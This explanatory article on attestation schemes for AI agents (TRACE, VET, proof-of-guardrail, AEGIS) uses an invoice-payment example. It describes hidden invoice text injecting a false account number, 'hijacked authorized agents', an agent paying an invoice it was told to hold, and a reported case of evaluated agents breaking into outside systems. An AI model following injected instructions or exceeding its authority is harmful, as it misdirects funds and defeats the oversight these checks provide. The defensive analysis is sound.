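The gateway also can't determine from an ordinary call whether a model initiated it. It can require a bearer token, but a vendor employee with the token could request a payment themselves. The gateway would check that payment against the rules and record it like any other.

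Several settings affect what the bank can conclude:

- The gateway normally issues one record per session, so the bank would receive it after paying. The company can choose to have one for every call instead.
- One attestation remains valid for 24 hours by default.
- In "advisory" mode the gateway logs a forbidden call but lets it through, so the bank should check the mode as well as the hash of the rules.
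- Software mode needs no TEE. The gateway signs these records too, but no hardware backs them.

Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, acknowledges several of these limits in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*. He writes that attestation doesn't prove that a policy is the right one. Citing TEE.fail, he says the design doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the machine. The design also doesn't yet cover the server that runs the tool. The project has tested its verifiers on genuine SEV-SNP and TDX evidence, but not yet on genuine TPM evidence.

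#### The backers' claims

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with general adoption of TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what ...", where "they" refers to AI models and agents. A TRACE record can support this claim for calls that pass through an intact gateway, but not for actions elsewhere or for what a tool did after receiving a call.

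In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Anand Pashupathy of Intel argued that hardware attestation would let companies make informed decisions before agents access data or use tools. That is plausible if the evidence arrives before the action, but cMCP by default produces one record at the end of a session, so it would need a different setting. Both companies sell products that would benefit from demand for this evidence.

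The foundation also reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use TRACE. It is unclear who will run the technical work. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as the host, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

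### When approved software does the wrong thing

Hidden text in the pump supplier's invoice, known as a prompt injection, can still make the unmodified agent pay the wrong account.

Under VET's definition, the agent's payment instruction is authentic because it appears in a valid trace. The web proof confirms that the model returned the false account number. Proof-of-guardrail confirms that the guardrail examined the instruction, and TRACE confirms that the gateway applied the approved rules. Whether anything stops the payment depends on what the guardrail and the rules check:

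| What happens | VET | Proof-of-guardrail | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's staff write the payment instruction themselves | Fails, unless they steer the model into producing it | Passes if they load an agent that outputs it and the guardrail accepts it | Passes if they send it through the gateway with a valid token and the rules allow it |
| The model's provider substitutes a cheaper model | Passes | Passes if the model runs outside the TEE | Passes |
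| Someone weakens the guardrail or the payment rules | Fails only if the AID covers them | Fails | Fails |
| Hidden text in the invoice changes the account | Passes | Depends on the guardrail | Depends on the rules |

The agent may also go beyond its instructions without any attacker. It might misread the treasurer's message to hold a real invoice and pay it instead, and the evidence would again be correct.

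MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) separates evidence about an application's identity from evidence about how it runs. The second kind includes evidence that the kernel and the application's processes are intact. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice can pass checks on both kinds of evidence.

*Attestation is All You Need* proposes checking the agent's actions instead. It calls an agent in this situation a "hijacked authorized agent", because the agent has valid credentials and permission for each action but is working for an attacker. Its system, AEGIS, gives every agent a list of permitted files, tools, network addresses and data volumes. A monitor on each machine reports the agent's requests to the operating system, and a central verifier compares them with the list. If an agent breaks the rules, AEGIS can slow it down, suspend it or cancel its credentials.

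In controlled tests, these lists alone detected 75% of the attacks. Adding a search for known attack patterns raised detection to 100%, with no false alarms on the harmless tasks tested. An attacker who stays within the permitted limits and avoids the known patterns could still succeed.

The Linux Foundation's new specification attracted interest partly because agents had recently acted outside their limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

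For the pump payment, AEGIS would probably see an encrypted connection to the company's usual bank, which is on the list. The false account number is inside that connection, so it has to be checked by something that can read the payment, such as a gateway with a list of approved accounts or the bank itself. That works for a supplier the company already knows. When an invoice gives new account details, an employee should call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.
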